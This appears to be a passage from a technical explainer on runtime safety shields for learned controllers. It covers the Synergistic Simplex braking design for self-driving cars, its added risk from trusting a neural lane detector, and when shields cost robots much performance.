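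*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the safety layer use the output of a neural network. The original design is a self-driving car that brakes when a verified laser-based detector finds an obstacle the learned system missed. The detector has no information about lanes, so the car also brakes for obstacles beside its path. In the new design, a neural network supplies the lane boundaries, so the safety layer brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane but only releases the throttle for one in the next lane.

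The team ran each simulated test ten times. With an undetected obstacle in the next lane, the car completed 70% of its routes, compared with 10% under the older design. With an obstacle in its own lane, both designs prevented every collision. Before taking over, the safety layer can also send its constraints to the driving software and request a new plan. In a separate simulator, this let the car finish 29 of 39 routes.

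The extra trust is in the lane detector. The proof covers a failure of the learned obstacle detector, but only if lane detection is correct. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane fault causes a wrong driving decision, f₂ the same chance for an obstacle fault, and f₃ the chance that a lane fault corrupts the safety layer. If both detectors fail, the risk of a wrong decision is f₁ in the older design and

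f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁)

in the new one. With f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5, the risk rises from 20% to 56%. It would be 92% with no safety layer.

In Bansal and colleagues' test, the outputs of both detectors came from a single network that read the same camera and laser data. They call the detectors independent because neither uses the other's output, but glare or a fault in the network's shared layers could corrupt both at once. A robot would face the same problem if its shield used a learned person detector to determine when to allow more torque.

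### When the cost is small and when it is large

A shield reduces performance only slightly when the policy has trained with the same limits and rarely reaches them. For instance, the H1's filter did not noticeably shorten the time the simulated robot stayed upright. The loss is large when the task requires commands that the shield rejects. When Haroon and colleagues fixed the pendulum's interval at 0.4 seconds, the fallback replaced 80.6% of the policy's decisions, so the policy's skill hardly mattered, and the average interval fell to 0.118 seconds.

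Changes to the robot can also turn a small performance loss into a large one. Reducing the cart-pole's mass by 30% raised overrides from almost none to 13.9% of decisions and cut the average interval by 37%. Varying the mass by up to 40% during training removed this sensitivity with almost no loss of normal performance.

Training cannot make up for a limit that blocks an essential movement, such as a torque cap too low for a humanoid to catch itself after a trip.
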